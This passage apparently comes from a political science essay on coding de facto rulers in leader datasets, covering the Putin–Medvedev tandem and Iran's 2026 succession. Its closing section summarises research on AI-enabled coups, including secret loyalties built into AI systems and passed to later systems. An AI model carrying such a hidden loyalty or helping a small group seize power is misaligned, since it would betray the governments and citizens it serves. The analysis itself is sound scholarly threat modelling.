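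What happened to Medvedev's orders is better evidence of who ruled than the seating. He called for abolishing the state corporations, which controlled huge public assets with little supervision. Three years later, Rogoża reports, only one of the eight had become an ordinary joint-stock company. In March 2011 he ordered ministers to leave the boards of state enterprises, but the departing ministers tried to replace themselves with trusted associates. In November 2010 he vetoed a law restricting demonstrations, but parliament soon passed an almost identical one, which he signed. He often criticised ministers but did not use his right to remove them until September 2011, when he dismissed Kudrin.

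Putin made most economic decisions. When the French oil company Total bought into the Russian gas producer Novatek in March 2011, the companies signed the agreement at Putin's residence. ExxonMobil and the state oil company Rosneft signed theirs in his presence that August. These ceremonies show that investors valued his consent, but not that he overstepped his office, since the economy was formally the prime minister's responsibility.

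### Georgia, Libya and the governors

In August 2008, three months after Medvedev's inauguration, Russia fought a short war with Georgia. Shevtsova and Kramer (2012), in *Medvedev the Phony*, point out that the war happened while he was president, and as president he was responsible for foreign and security policy. It is harder to say who made the decisions. Putin had chosen the officials who ran the security agencies, and the two men later gave conflicting accounts of when they first spoke after the fighting began. They did not openly disagree about going to war, so the episode does not show whose view would have prevailed if they had.

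Medvedev's early diplomacy is ambiguous for the same reason. RFE/RL's *Russia*, a news report from early in his term, found that a speech he gave in Berlin was more conciliatory than Putin's speeches but had much the same content. Either a president following instructions or one who agreed with Putin could have given that speech.

The two men did disagree openly over Libya. In March 2011 Russia abstained on a UN Security Council resolution authorising force there, which allowed the resolution to pass. Russia abstained although it had usually vetoed such proposals and several large companies close to the ruling elite had business in Libya. Putin publicly criticised the resolution, and Medvedev called his words "unacceptable". This is the best evidence that Medvedev could make policy against Putin's stated wishes. It would be stronger if Putin had tried to stop the abstention beforehand, but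 nobody has shown that he did. He may have regarded the vote as Medvedev's responsibility.

Medvedev also had real influence over Russia's regional governors, whom the president nominated and regional parliaments confirmed. He replaced or reappointed more than half of them, often despite the doubts of the federal envoys who supervised the regions. But Baturo and Mikhaylov report that, at least in Medvedev's first year, the head of the presidential administration asked Putin to approve the candidates before Medvedev saw the list. When the governor of Primorye, in the Far East, risked losing his post, he discussed it with both Medvedev and Putin.

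The most important of these posts was mayor of Moscow. In September 2010 Medvedev dismissed Yuri Luzhkov, one of Russia's most powerful politicians, who had run the city for almost 20 years. Sources told the newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta* that Medvedev and Putin could not agree on a successor, and that the choice would show whether Medvedev was gaining power. Medvedev could not install his own ally, and the post went to Sergei Sobyanin, a close associate of Putin.

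### The exchange of posts

On 24 September 2011, Putin and Medvedev announced at a United Russia congress that Putin would run for president and Medvedev would become prime minister. They said they had agreed on this years before. If so, Medvedev had been holding the presidency for Putin all along, and the two were never competing for it.

Much of the evidence suggests that the choice of candidate had stayed open for longer. The newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that even at the end of August the political elite did not know who the candidate would be. A journalist at the congress recalled that somebody had that same day written Medvedev's name by hand into a blank space at the top of the party's list of candidates. Kudrin, the finance minister, said the announcement took him completely by surprise. He recalled Medvedev stressing at practically every meeting that he wanted a second nomination,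 and said he had never thought Medvedev was pretending.

Kudrin is a useful witness because he attended those meetings and had little reason to flatter a president who had just dismissed him. But he was describing what Medvedev wanted, which doesn't establish that Medvedev had the power to do it. Argüello also sincerely wanted to govern Nicaragua, but he did not control the National Guard.

*Vedomosti*'s sources also thought Putin had blocked Medvedev earlier that year. Medvedev could have declared his candidacy at a major press conference in May 2011, but just before it Putin unexpectedly launched his own political movement, the All-Russia People's Front, and Medvedev did not declare. He still had the legal power to dismiss Putin but did not use it. He may have thought he would lose, since United Russia and most senior officials owed more to Putin than to him. Loyalty or an old promise would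 explain his restraint equally well.

### What the governors' speeches reveal

Governors had a strong interest in knowing which of the two men would be president after 2012, because that man would decide whether to reappoint them. They were also better informed than foreign diplomats or journalists. Researchers could not expect frank answers from them in a survey, so Baturo and Mikhaylov used their speeches instead. They collected 233 annual addresses that governors gave to regional parliaments between November 2008 and August 2012, all but about a dozen of those given, and measured whether each governor sounded more like Medvedev or more like Putin.

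This approach works only if the two leaders spoke differently, and they did. In his 2009 address to parliament, Medvedev used "modernisation" 20 times, "freedom" and related words 13 times, "corruption" 11 times and "democracy" eight times. Putin's address that year contained none of these words. The two men mentioned "stability" and "energy" about equally often.

Baturo and Mikhaylov used a method called Wordscore. The researcher first assigns positions to two reference texts, here −1 to Medvedev's address and +1 to Putin's. Each word then gets a score based on which leader used it more, and a governor's speech gets the average score of its words. Words that appear in neither reference text, such as local place names, do not count.

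An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose each leader gives a speech of 100 words and uses only three different ones.

| Word | Uses by Medvedev | Uses by Putin | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modernisation | 30 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Stability | 10 | 30 | +0.5 |
| Citizens | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Three quarters of the uses of "modernisation" are Medvedev's, so its score is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. Suppose "stability" scores +0.5 and "citizens" scores 0. A governor who says "modernisation" 20 times, "stability" 20 times and "citizens" 60 times then scores 0. If the next year he says them 10, 25 and 65 times, he scores 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.075. Although the scale runs from −1 to +1, Putin's own speech would score only +0.10, because both men use most of its words. The governor has therefore moved three quarters of the way from the centre to Putin.

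The real scores are compressed in the same way. On the plot for 2012, Medvedev scores −0.388 and Putin +0.388. Baturo and Mikhaylov plot the governors' yearly averages with 95 per cent confidence intervals but do not list the numbers, and that plot's axis runs only from about −0.1 to 0.2. Each "year" runs from one presidential address to the next, except that the 2011 group ends at the announcement of 24 September and the 2012 group ends on 1 August.

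| Group of speeches | Average position of the governors |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Very close to the centre |
| 2010 | Similar, with some movement towards Medvedev |
| 2011 | Clearly closer to Putin |
| 2012 | Closer still to Putin |

The governors had thus begun to sound more like Putin before anyone announced his return. Even in 2012, their average position was at most about halfway between the centre and Putin's.

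The trend is less certain than it looks, because the reference texts changed every year. Suppose that in the invented example Medvedev's next speech has 40 uses of "modernisation", 10 of "stability" and 50 of "citizens", while Putin and a governor at 0 repeat their old speeches word for word. The governor's score rises to about +0.035, roughly a quarter of the way to Putin's new score of 0.145, because Medvedev's language has moved away from the governor's. Medvedev did put more emphasis on political modernisation in 2010 and 2011, so his changes may explain some of the governors' apparent shift. Scoring every speech against the same pair of reference texts would help check this.

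The set of speakers also changed. The plots show about 40 governors for 2009 and about 65 for 2010, partly because a law Medvedev signed in March 2010 required governors to report to their parliaments every year. Putin's own address was a report on the government's work, so governors' reports on roads and hospitals might resemble his for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Following only the governors who spoke every year would remove the effect of new speakers, but not the effect of governors giving a different kind of speech.

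Even a perfect measure of the governors' loyalties would not show who ruled at the time. A governor who believed that Medvedev was in charge in 2011 but that Putin would be president in 2012 had good reason to sound like Putin. Baturo and Mikhaylov accept that their results may partly reflect uncertainty over who would run. Still, Simon's work on power suggests that such expectations also affect present power. If officials think a president will be gone in a year, they have less reason to carry out his orders now.

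The near-neutral average of 2009 could mean that the governors thought the two men equally powerful, or that they did not know which man held more power and cautiously borrowed phrases from both.

### Separating the office from its holder

Expert ratings compare the two men more directly. *Nezavisimaya Gazeta* publishes a monthly ranking in which about 50 experts, many of them political journalists and commentators, score the influence of 100 leading politicians from 1 to 10. Between November 2008 and 24 September 2011, Putin averaged 9.42 and Medvedev 9.15. The monthly gap averaged 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Medvedev scored higher than Putin in only two months, September 2009 and June 2010.

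Baturo and Elkink estimated the influence of office and person using the same newspaper's rankings from November 1994 to March 2011, which contain 19,675 monthly scores for 484 politicians. They sorted the politicians' posts into 48 categories, 18 of which, such as prime minister, have only one holder at a time. They left out people without a political office, such as businessmen and former politicians, which reduced the main sample to 16,562 scores.

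Changes of job make it possible to separate the effect of the office from that of the person. Suppose A scores 9 as president and B scores 7 as prime minister, then they swap posts and both score 8. If every score is the sum of a fixed amount for the office and a fixed amount for the person, A's original lead of 2 points is the presidency's advantage plus A's personal advantage. After the swap these two advantages cancel out, so each must be worth 1 point. The full model does this for hundreds of people at once and also allows for changes in the general level of scores over time.

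In the main estimate, holding an office one standard deviation more influential than average adds 1.08 points to a politician's score, while being personally one standard deviation more influential adds 0.54. The ratio of office to person is the first number divided by the second, or 2.

| Data and model | Ratio of office to person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2011 | 1.99 | ±0.22 |
| 1994 to 2003 | 2.04 | ±0.21 |
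| 2004 to 2011 | 1.49 | ±0.19 |
| 1994 to 2011, allowing for patrons' influence | 1.87 | ±0.22 |
| 1994 to 2011, allowing influence to drift over time | 1.18 | ±0.14 |

Offices seem to have mattered less in the later Putin years, as one would expect if power was becoming more personal. The estimate fell from 2.04 to 1.49. If the two estimates are independent, this fall is a little under twice its uncertainty, so it is probably real. A similar ranking of Ukrainian politicians gave results close to those for Russia in roughly the same years.

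Office could count for so much even though the prime minister outranked the president, because the ratio describes the political elite as a whole. Becoming president makes an enormous difference to someone who has been running a remote region. It makes less difference to a prime minister, since the presidency and the premiership are the two most influential offices in the ranking. If scores are the sum of office and person, Putin's average lead of about 0.27 points means that his personal advantage over Medvedev was slightly larger than the presidency's advantage over the premiership.

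The model is poorly suited to detecting a change in the balance between the two men because it assumes that each person's influence is constant, so it cannot show Medvedev gaining authority of his own as president. When Baturo and Elkink let influence rise or fall steadily over time, the ratio dropped to 1.18, though they warn that its meaning is then unclear. They also acknowledge that the estimated importance of office may be too high if a patron's network decides who gets the good posts. In Russia this is a serious possibility. If a minister had his post only because he was Putin's friend, the model would still attribute his influence to the ministry.

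The scores measure reputation. Baturo and Elkink checked whether the experts respond to more than job titles, and found that approval ratings and media coverage also affect the scores. That is reassuring, but it also means a politician can gain points by being conspicuous. Medvedev scored higher than Putin in two months, both times after a run of prominent speeches and public appearances, including his liberal manifesto *Russia, Forward!* in September 2009. He is not known to have won an argument with Putin in either month.

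Baturo and Mikhaylov treat the experts' scores as confirming their own results, because both show Medvedev close to Putin until late 2010 and then falling behind. The agreement is some evidence, but governors and experts read the same newspapers and could have made the same mistake. Neither source records what happened when the two men disagreed in private.

### Was power shared?

Shevtsova and Kramer are the most dismissive of Medvedev, writing that he "had the power only to speak, not act". They point out that corruption remained pervasive despite his campaign against it, and that the authorities put the oligarch Mikhail Khodorkovsky on trial a second time during his presidency. Rogoża similarly concludes that Medvedev acted as a loyal representative of Putin's elite. Both accounts appeared after Putin's planned return was announced in September 2011, when it was easy to see Medvedev's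 whole presidency as preparation for it.

Medvedev's unkept promises are also weaker evidence than they appear. Putin may have obstructed him, or Medvedev may never have intended to keep them. He later said that he had never been a liberal. His orders about state corporations and company boards are stronger evidence, because they were formal and specific, and officials ignored them.

Baturo and Mikhaylov call Medvedev "neither a figurehead president nor a fully-fledged successor" and compare his arrangement with Putin to Mexico around 1930, when presidents intermittently shared power with Calles. They add that after returning to the presidency, Putin replaced officials Medvedev had appointed and introduced new restrictions on civil liberties, which would have been unnecessary if Medvedev had changed nothing. Yet they also say that Putin remained the de facto leader throughout. These claims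 are compatible if Medvedev was a junior partner who could decide some matters himself but could not challenge Putin's position.

The evidence seems to fit best with Putin holding most of the power and Medvedev holding some. Libya and the choice of governors are hard to explain if Medvedev was a pure figurehead, and the experts would be unlikely to have scored a pure figurehead so close to Putin for so long. But Putin kept control of the party, the economy and most senior appointments, and he got the outcome he wanted on the presidency. If a dataset can list only one person, it should be Putin. The case for him is weaker than the case for Deng in the 1980s, because no published party decision, and no insider's memoir comparable to Zhao's, shows Medvedev referring important questions to Putin.

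### How datasets record the four years

Under Archigos's default rule, Medvedev counts as Russia's ruler from 2008 to 2012, so Archigos could list Putin for those years only as an exception. One Earth Future's REIGN builds on Archigos.

Other datasets' rules also favour Medvedev. Russia easily meets Cruz and colleagues' test for a presidential system, so their rule gives Putin for 2008, because he was still president on 1 January, and Medvedev for 2009 to 2012. Chatterton and colleagues' instructions also lead the coder to choose the president, unless the coder marks both men as joint leaders. Polity IV lists both men as executives.

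Whether Putin or Medvedev is named as ruler has large effects, even though the period lasted only four years. Putin first became acting president on 31 December 1999, and the Archigos dataset runs to the end of 2015.

| | If Medvedev is the ruler, 2008–2012 | If Putin is the ruler, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader spells to the end of 2015 | Putin 8.4 years, Medvedev 4.0, Putin 3.7 | Putin 16.0 years |
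| Exits from power | Two, both regular | None |
| Ruler during the Georgia war | In his fourth month | In his ninth year |
| Ruler's public view of the Libya resolution | Defended Russia's abstention | Criticised the resolution |

Listing Medvedev as the ruler makes it look as if a powerful president obeyed a term limit, left office safely and later made a comeback. A researcher studying whether term limits restrain strong leaders would count 2008 as a success. The data would also attribute the Georgia war to a new and untested leader, which matters to anyone studying whether such leaders are especially likely to fight.

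Listing Putin corrects both errors but creates a smaller one, because it would attribute Russia's abstention on Libya to him even though he publicly attacked the resolution it let through. A second column naming Medvedev as junior partner from May 2008 until the September 2011 announcement would prevent this. Researchers who need a single ruler could ignore the column, and those studying foreign policy could check whether using it changes their results.

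## Who rules Iran, and how would a coder know?

For most of the period since 1979, Iran has been easier to code than China or Russia, because the person with the most power has also held the most powerful office. The Supreme Leader, a cleric, has authority over the armed forces, the judiciary and state broadcasting, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Voters elect the president, who governs within limits the leader sets. Article 113 of the constitution makes the president the highest official after the leader, as Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* reports. The president chairs the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and security policy, but under Article 176 its decisions take effect only when the leader confirms them.

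### Khomeini and Ali Khamenei

A dataset of effective rulers should therefore name the two men who held this post, Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei, instead of Iran's presidents. Their entries would look like this.

| Ruler | Start | Entry | End | Exit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhollah Khomeini | February 1979 | Irregular (revolution) | June 1989 | Natural death | 10.3 years |
| Ali Khamenei | June 1989 | Regular | February 2026 | Killed by foreign states | 36.7 years |

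Archigos stops too early to include the end of Khamenei's rule.

A list of presidents would give very different data. Khamenei was president from 1981 to 1989, so he would appear as Iran's ruler while Khomeini was in charge, with a regular exit in 1989. The list would miss his killing in 2026, but it would count two presidents as rulers who died in office: Mohammad-Ali Rajai, killed by a bomb in 1981, and Ebrahim Raisi, killed in a helicopter crash in 2024.

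The office of Supreme Leader identifies Iran's ruler only from December 1979, when voters approved the constitution that created it. Before then, Khomeini held no state office, and Mehdi Bazargan, the prime minister he had appointed, ran the government until November. For those months, a coder has to use other evidence to identify Khomeini as the ruler, such as his appointment of Bazargan.

Khamenei's first years were also less clear than the table suggests. Khomeini had intended the cleric Hussein Ali Montazeri to succeed him, but they fell out after Montazeri criticised the mass execution of political prisoners in 1988. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani then arranged the meeting at which the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, picked Khamenei. Rafsanjani became president two months later. A coder working in 1990 could reasonably have wondered which of the two men was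 ruling.

By 2011 there was little doubt that Khamenei ruled Iran. When President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad forced out his intelligence minister that April, Khamenei reinstated the minister. Ahmadinejad stayed away from cabinet meetings for about eleven days before giving in.

### The succession of 2026

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei. A temporary council held his powers for the next eight days. As Article 111 of the constitution requires, its members were the president, Masoud Pezeshkian, the head of the judiciary, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, and a jurist from the Guardian Council (which vets laws), Alireza Arafi. A dataset that allows only one ruler at a time cannot accurately record even this lawful and public arrangement.

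On 8 March the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. He had been his father's aide and had avoided public attention. The strikes that killed his father also burned one side of Mojtaba's body, including his face, according to American intelligence sources cited in the CNN report *Iran’s injured supreme leader out of public view but still shaping strategy* (Cohen, Bertrand and Sciutto, 2026).

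The National's *Iran overhauls intelligence ministry on Mojtaba Khamenei's orders* (2026) reports that Khamenei had still not appeared in public by 30 November. He communicates through written messages. The most recent, on 26 November, called on the Basij, a volunteer militia, to expand its reach across Iranian society. Nobody disputes that he is supreme leader, but accounts differ on who uses the office's powers.

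### The official account

Iranian officials say that Mojtaba governs from hiding. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Iran’s supreme leader remains invisible 6 months into an existential war* (2026) cites officials and other insiders who say he often meets top figures, receives all major reports and makes the final decision on every important issue, but leaves daily business to others. They explain his absence by the risk of assassination, which is real. However, they would probably say the same if he were incapacitated, because the security council's decisions need his confirmation, and admitting that he could not give it would cast doubt on whether those decisions were legal.

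The officials' statements also conflict. In March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied that Mojtaba had been injured and called him completely healthy and in control, according to Ynet's *US intel*. Other officials later confirmed that he was wounded. In an interview published in July, Araghchi said he had never met the new leader and doubted that more than one or a few people had seen him, according to NIAC's *Why Iran’s Supreme Leader Has Not Been Seen or Heard*. Araghchi therefore cannot have based his March statement on his own observation.

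Pezeshkian is a more useful witness, because he says he has met Mojtaba, but his account has changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | What Pezeshkian said |
|---|---|
| Early May | He had met Mojtaba for two and a half hours |
| 21 July | Their interactions were increasing day by day |
| Early August | Communication was "very difficult at the moment" |
| 10 August | He had held a seven-hour meeting with Mojtaba |
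| 27 September | He had met Mojtaba twice, and Mojtaba was completely healthy |
| 9 November | Mojtaba had told officials to seek a negotiated settlement with the United States |

These statements can all be true. State media dated the long meeting to late July, and Pezeshkian could have had two long meetings with Mojtaba but communicated poorly with him the rest of the time. But a president who saw the leader twice in more than six months could not have known who was making decisions from day to day. Pezeshkian also favours negotiations, which hardliners oppose, so he gains by attributing that policy to Mojtaba.

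The opposition broadcaster *Iran International* gave a different account of one of these meetings. It claimed that Pezeshkian spent only a few minutes with Mojtaba in a dark car, could not see his face and was unsure of his voice. *Amid reports of health, new Mojtaba Khamenei's video surfaces* repeats the claim, but nobody has confirmed it. The same article cites a report of 7 August in which sources close to Pezeshkian called Mojtaba's condition critical and said news of his death would not surprise them. Nearly four months later, Iran had not announced his death.

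### What American officials say

American officials have come to credit Mojtaba with a larger role. In March the White House reportedly believed that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's political system, was effectively running the country. Cohen and colleagues report that by early May intelligence agencies judged that Mojtaba was helping to shape war strategy and probably the negotiations with Washington. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw signs that he was "increasingly engaging at some level", and President Donald Trump said he was "involved, absolutely", according to *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, an AFP report in Space War.

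These statements are more credible than the Iranian ones because they come from an enemy government with no wish to flatter Mojtaba. Still, American officials who want a deal have reason to believe that somebody in Tehran can approve one. Their evidence also depends on the people who communicate with Mojtaba, because he uses no electronic devices and sends messages by courier. Some analysts at the American intelligence agencies wondered whether those people were exaggerating their access so they could invoke his authority.

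The intelligence sources disagreed. One told CNN that Mojtaba was fairly removed from decisions and that senior Guard officers ran daily operations with the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. Another said there was no sign that Mojtaba was giving orders regularly, but also no proof that he wasn't.

### Guard commanders

The Guards were powerful long before the war and have gained influence since it began. In April Reuters reported that their commanders played a dominant role in decisions, with Mojtaba still at the top of the structure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told CNN that the system used Mojtaba to approve broad decisions but not negotiating tactics. Attributing a decision to Mojtaba also protects the negotiators from criticism at home. If Vaez is right, Mojtaba could still be the ruler, provided he can refuse what the commanders propose.

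In early March Pezeshkian apologised to Gulf countries for Iranian attacks and promised to restrain further ones, then partly backed down after figures associated with the Guards criticised him. This shows the Guards' strength against the president. It does not show whether the commanders could overrule Mojtaba, because ABP Live dates the Reuters report of the dispute to 7 March, the day before the Assembly chose him.

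The obvious candidate among the commanders is Ahmad Vahidi, the Guards' commander-in-chief. His post gives him command of troops, but there is little evidence that he alone decides national policy. In April, Vice President JD Vance asked Gulf governments who in Tehran had the authority to negotiate. Officials from at least one of them said it was Ghalibaf, a former Guard commander who now leads parliament. Ghalibaf led the first round of talks, which ended without an agreement.

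Atlantico's *L’Iran fonctionne désormais sans son guide suprême et voilà qui gouverne réellement* (2026) contains the most extreme version of this account. The journalist Emmanuel Razavi cites sources inside the regime who suggest that Mojtaba may be in a deep coma while others impose decisions in his name. No other evidence supports the coma claim. Even Razavi describes the Guards as divided into factions, so proving the coma would not identify a single ruler.

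### Power divided among several bodies

Many reports describe shared rule instead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (July 2026) says that a group of military, religious and civilian figures has led decision-making since Ali Khamenei was killed. Reuters' sources say the centre of the system is the security council, where the top Guard commanders sit with Pezeshkian and Ghalibaf, though several of the sources insist that Mojtaba makes the final decisions.

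Reinhard Schulze, a German scholar of Islam, names six men: Vahidi, Ghalibaf, Mohseni-Ejei, the council's secretary Mohsen Rezaei, General Ali Abdollahi and the former intelligence chief Hossein Taeb. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026), a Romanian summary of his analysis, describes them as a cartel whose members cooperate but may have different interests. Schulze presents this as an assessment of informal power, not as proof that the six meet as a body. Four days after Schulze's analysis appeared, in *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (2026), Potkin Azarmehr, a writer hostile to the regime, referred without qualification to a "six-man council" running Iran. A coder who counted both articles as evidence for such a council might be counting one inference twice.

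Schulze leaves Pezeshkian off the list, but Reuters' sources include him. If power lies with the security council, he has some as its chair, but if it lies with an informal group of security men, he may have very little.

Rezaei's recent appointments suggest that the council's staff is taking on more of the government's work. He has appointed officials to handle energy, infrastructure and food security, according to Gulf News' *Iran’s quiet power shift*. Ministers already run these areas, and one Iranian news site called the appointees his "private cabinet", NDTV's *ईरान पर मोजतबा खामेनेई करते जा रहे पकड़ मजबूत* reports. The Mehr news agency's political desk replied that the appointees were there to improve coordination and would not form a parallel government.

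### Is Mojtaba taking control?

The same changes could also be signs that Mojtaba's power is growing. In August he reportedly made six military appointments in 48 hours. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, treats these as filling gaps the war had left. On 9 August Mojtaba named Rezaei as his representative on the security council, and Pezeshkian then made Rezaei its secretary. At least six senior clerics have recently recognised Mojtaba as a religious authority whose rulings Shia Muslims should follow.

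On 29 November parliament approved an overhaul of the Intelligence Ministry. It would place a representative of the leader inside the ministry and give the leader the final say over who runs its new internal security organisation. Raz Zimmt, who studies Iran at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, told The National that this would strengthen the control of the leader "and his office". He sees it as part of Mojtaba's effort to consolidate his rule.

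If aides or commanders are acting in Mojtaba's name, a law that strengthens his office also strengthens them. The overhaul would also drop the requirement that the minister have advanced clerical training, which could open the post to a Guard officer. Ghalibaf, whom several accounts list among the men really in charge, told the public that Mojtaba had ordered the overhaul.

Rezaei commanded the Guards from 1981 to 1997, so a coder would expect his promotion whether Mojtaba trusts the Guards or they control him. An appointment that the commanders had opposed would be better evidence of Mojtaba's power.

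### Messages in his name

A leader who speaks in public shows that he is alive, makes clear what he wants, and can contradict aides who misrepresent him. Most rulers have speechwriters, but a ruler who delivers a speech himself has at least agreed to say it. Mojtaba's written messages do none of this reliably, because a newsreader or cleric reads them out and his office could draft them without him.

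Written messages from a leader in hiding prove little about who is in charge. The Afghan Taliban kept issuing statements in the name of their leader, Mullah Omar, for about two years after his death in 2013, including one that endorsed peace talks. Osama bin Laden was alive and communicating by courier, and letters that American forces found when they killed him in 2011 show that he was trying to direct al-Qaeda's affiliates, some of which ignored him. It would have been hard for an outsider to tell these two cases apart.

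The content of Mojtaba's messages does not help much either. They closely follow his father's line on the United States and Israel. A loyal son would write such messages, but so would office staff who wanted to avoid suspicion. If both explanations predict the same messages, more messages like these should not change a coder's opinion.

His silence at important moments may be more informative. He did not attend his father's burial in July or issue a message for it, according to National Herald's *Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's prolonged absence now presents a challenge*. Fear of assassination explains his absence but not the lack of a written message. However, if his office were inventing messages, it would have had good reason to invent one for the burial.

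### Recordings that nobody can check

On 2 August *Hamshahri*, a newspaper affiliated with Tehran's city government, published a video explaining why Iran had released no recording of Mojtaba. According to NIAC's summary, the video argued that echoes reveal the size and surfaces of a room, and that background noise can identify a site. Microphones also pick up the hum of the electricity grid, which runs at 50 or 60 hertz with small fluctuations. An analyst can compare that hum with grid records to work out when, and roughly where, a recording was made.

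This is a reasonable concern, but the same traces would help outsiders confirm that a recording was genuine and recent, so removing them to protect Mojtaba would make the recording weaker evidence. Iran could partly avoid this problem by, for example, releasing old footage from a place he has left for good. His father also released video messages from hiding during the war of June 2025, although the threat is greater now that an attack on a leader has succeeded. *Hamshahri* also said in its video that breathing and pauses reveal a speaker's health, so a wish to hide Mojtaba's condition could also explain the silence.

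Published images of Mojtaba Khamenei have added to the uncertainty. In July an Iranian news photograph of him turned out to have been edited or generated with Google's AI tools, according to CBC's *Fact check* (2026). On 8 August the Mehr news agency released a video of him talking to people around him, without saying when or where it was filmed (Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026)). An Iranian source soon told the Russian agency TASS that the video predated his appointment, as Говорит Москва's *В Иране назвали опубликованное видео с Моджабой Хаменеи старым* reports. More footage followed on 24 August, and it too predates his appointment, according to an image caption in Hafezi and McDowall's *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (2026).

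None of this proves that he is dead or powerless. Somebody may have used an AI tool just to sharpen an old photograph, and officials may have released old footage because new footage seemed too dangerous. But each misleading image makes viewers less likely to believe a genuine one.

On 22 November, media linked to the Guards released a video said to show the Assembly choosing Mojtaba in March. Azarmehr objects that only about 30 clerics are visible, although according to the official account 59 of the 88 members attended and 49 voted for Mojtaba. He also suspects the video was AI-generated because three clerics on the platform barely move. The empty seats are the better objection, since people at formal meetings often sit still. In any case, the video could only show how Mojtaba got the office, not whether he has used its powers since.

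### What a coder could enter today

A coder working in early December 2026 has four main choices.

| Entry for Iran since 8 March 2026 | Main evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mojtaba Khamenei | He holds the office that identified the last ruler | No public recording shows him acting as leader |
| Ahmad Vahidi | He commands the Guards | No sign that he can overrule the other leading figures |
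| A collective | Many reports of shared decisions | Sources disagree about its members |
| Mojtaba Khamenei, provisionally | As for the first entry, with the doubt recorded | Researchers must decide how to treat the doubt |

Naming Vahidi as ruler would require a coder to make an exception, and the evidence for one is weak. Nobody has shown that the other leaders habitually follow his instructions or that he could punish Mojtaba for refusing them. Choosing him as the most prominent general would also be arbitrary, because Ghalibaf and Rezaei also have claims.

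A collective entry may well be closest to the truth, particularly for the spring and early summer. Using Chatterton and colleagues' dataset, a coder could mark several people as joint de facto leaders, but would have to decide which ones. Bell's category of indirect military junta avoids that problem, but to use it the coder would have to assume that Mojtaba is a puppet, which nobody has established.

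The provisional entry seems best. It should name Mojtaba from 8 March, mark the judgement as highly uncertain, and list the senior Guard commanders and the security council as possible rulers. This keeps the default that worked for his father and for Khomeini after 1979, and the coder can replace the entry if better evidence appears. The temporary council needs its own note for the eight days before 8 March. A dataset without room for such notes would have to list Mojtaba as if his case were as clear as his father's.

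### Evidence that would settle it

A genuine public appearance would settle whether Mojtaba is alive and able to speak. A long, unscripted conversation with a foreign visitor who already knew him would be better evidence, because his aides could not easily prepare every answer. Neither would prove that he rules. For that, a coder would need a case in which he and the commanders wanted different things and he prevailed, such as Vahidi leaving office after Mojtaba dismissed him against the Guards' wishes. No evidence so far allows a coder to apply this test.

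The negotiations with Washington could help show how much power Mojtaba holds. If he publicly approved an agreement that leading commanders had opposed, and they carried it out, it would be hard to maintain that he only signs what they propose. If the Guards wrecked an agreement he had clearly endorsed, he would look more like a figurehead, or at least like a leader who did not control them. At present, the main evidence that he gave the instruction to negotiate is Pezeshkian's word.

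The Assembly of Experts could also declare him incapable, which would bring back a temporary council under Article 111. That would establish that he had lost power by then, but not when. Medical records, couriers' testimony or drafts of his messages with his own corrections could show when he lost it, though they may not appear for decades.

Later evidence may change the dates of a spell as well as the ruler's name. If Mojtaba turns out to have been unconscious since March, the coder should remove his spell and record whoever decided in his place. If he recovered and took control in August, when the military appointments came, the coder should assign the first five months to the collective and start his spell in August. If he was in charge all along, the coder would only need to delete the warning.

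## Could coders recognise an AI developer ruling through an official?

Trujillo, Somoza and Deng could govern without the top title because other people, such as officers, party members and officials who owed them their jobs, carried out their wishes. An AI developer (a company that trains an AI system and controls its updates and access, or the people who run that company) might be able to rely on software instead.

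Suppose a president keeps his office and signs every order, but his government uses one company's AI systems to draft its budgets, sort its intelligence and direct its drones, and would need years to replace them. The company's leaders can change what the systems recommend or withdraw the systems altogether. If the president has to accept the company's wishes on ministers, taxes and war, he is a figurehead, and a coder should look for the ruler inside the company. Nobody has documented such a case. Researchers have tested whether outsiders can detect hidden loyalties in AI systems, and two American disputes raise parts of the same question.

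### How AI could help a few people take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, points out that anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or warn the press. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a small group could seize power with far fewer of them.

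Davidson and colleagues describe three routes. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey him personally instead of the law or the institution. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The system would work normally for the government until it had a chance to help that person or group, and it might pass the loyalty on to later systems it helped to train. Finally, a few people in a company could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber attacks.

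These routes would leave different evidence. Open loyalty should be visible in a system's specifications or in the orders it accepts. Exclusive access requires no change to the government's own systems, so inspecting them would not reveal it. Davidson and colleagues mostly discuss seizures of power. An open coup is fairly easy to code because someone else takes the title, but a developer who left the president in place would be harder to notice.

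The argument depends on AI systems being able to do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and on governments letting them do it. A government would be much harder to control if it bought from several competing companies and kept enough trained staff to work without their systems. Employees might also expose a plot, though fewer people would need to know about it than in an ordinary coup. Another objection is that the plotters would have to trust the AI systems that put them in power, and might lose control to those systems.

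### The developer's means of control

Training determines how a system tends to behave. The developer can then steer it with written instructions that the system reads before each user's question, or replace it with an updated version. A developer that runs the system on its own computers can also cut off access and log what officials ask. It would learn from those logs what a government was planning, much as Chernenko did from the party leadership's paperwork.

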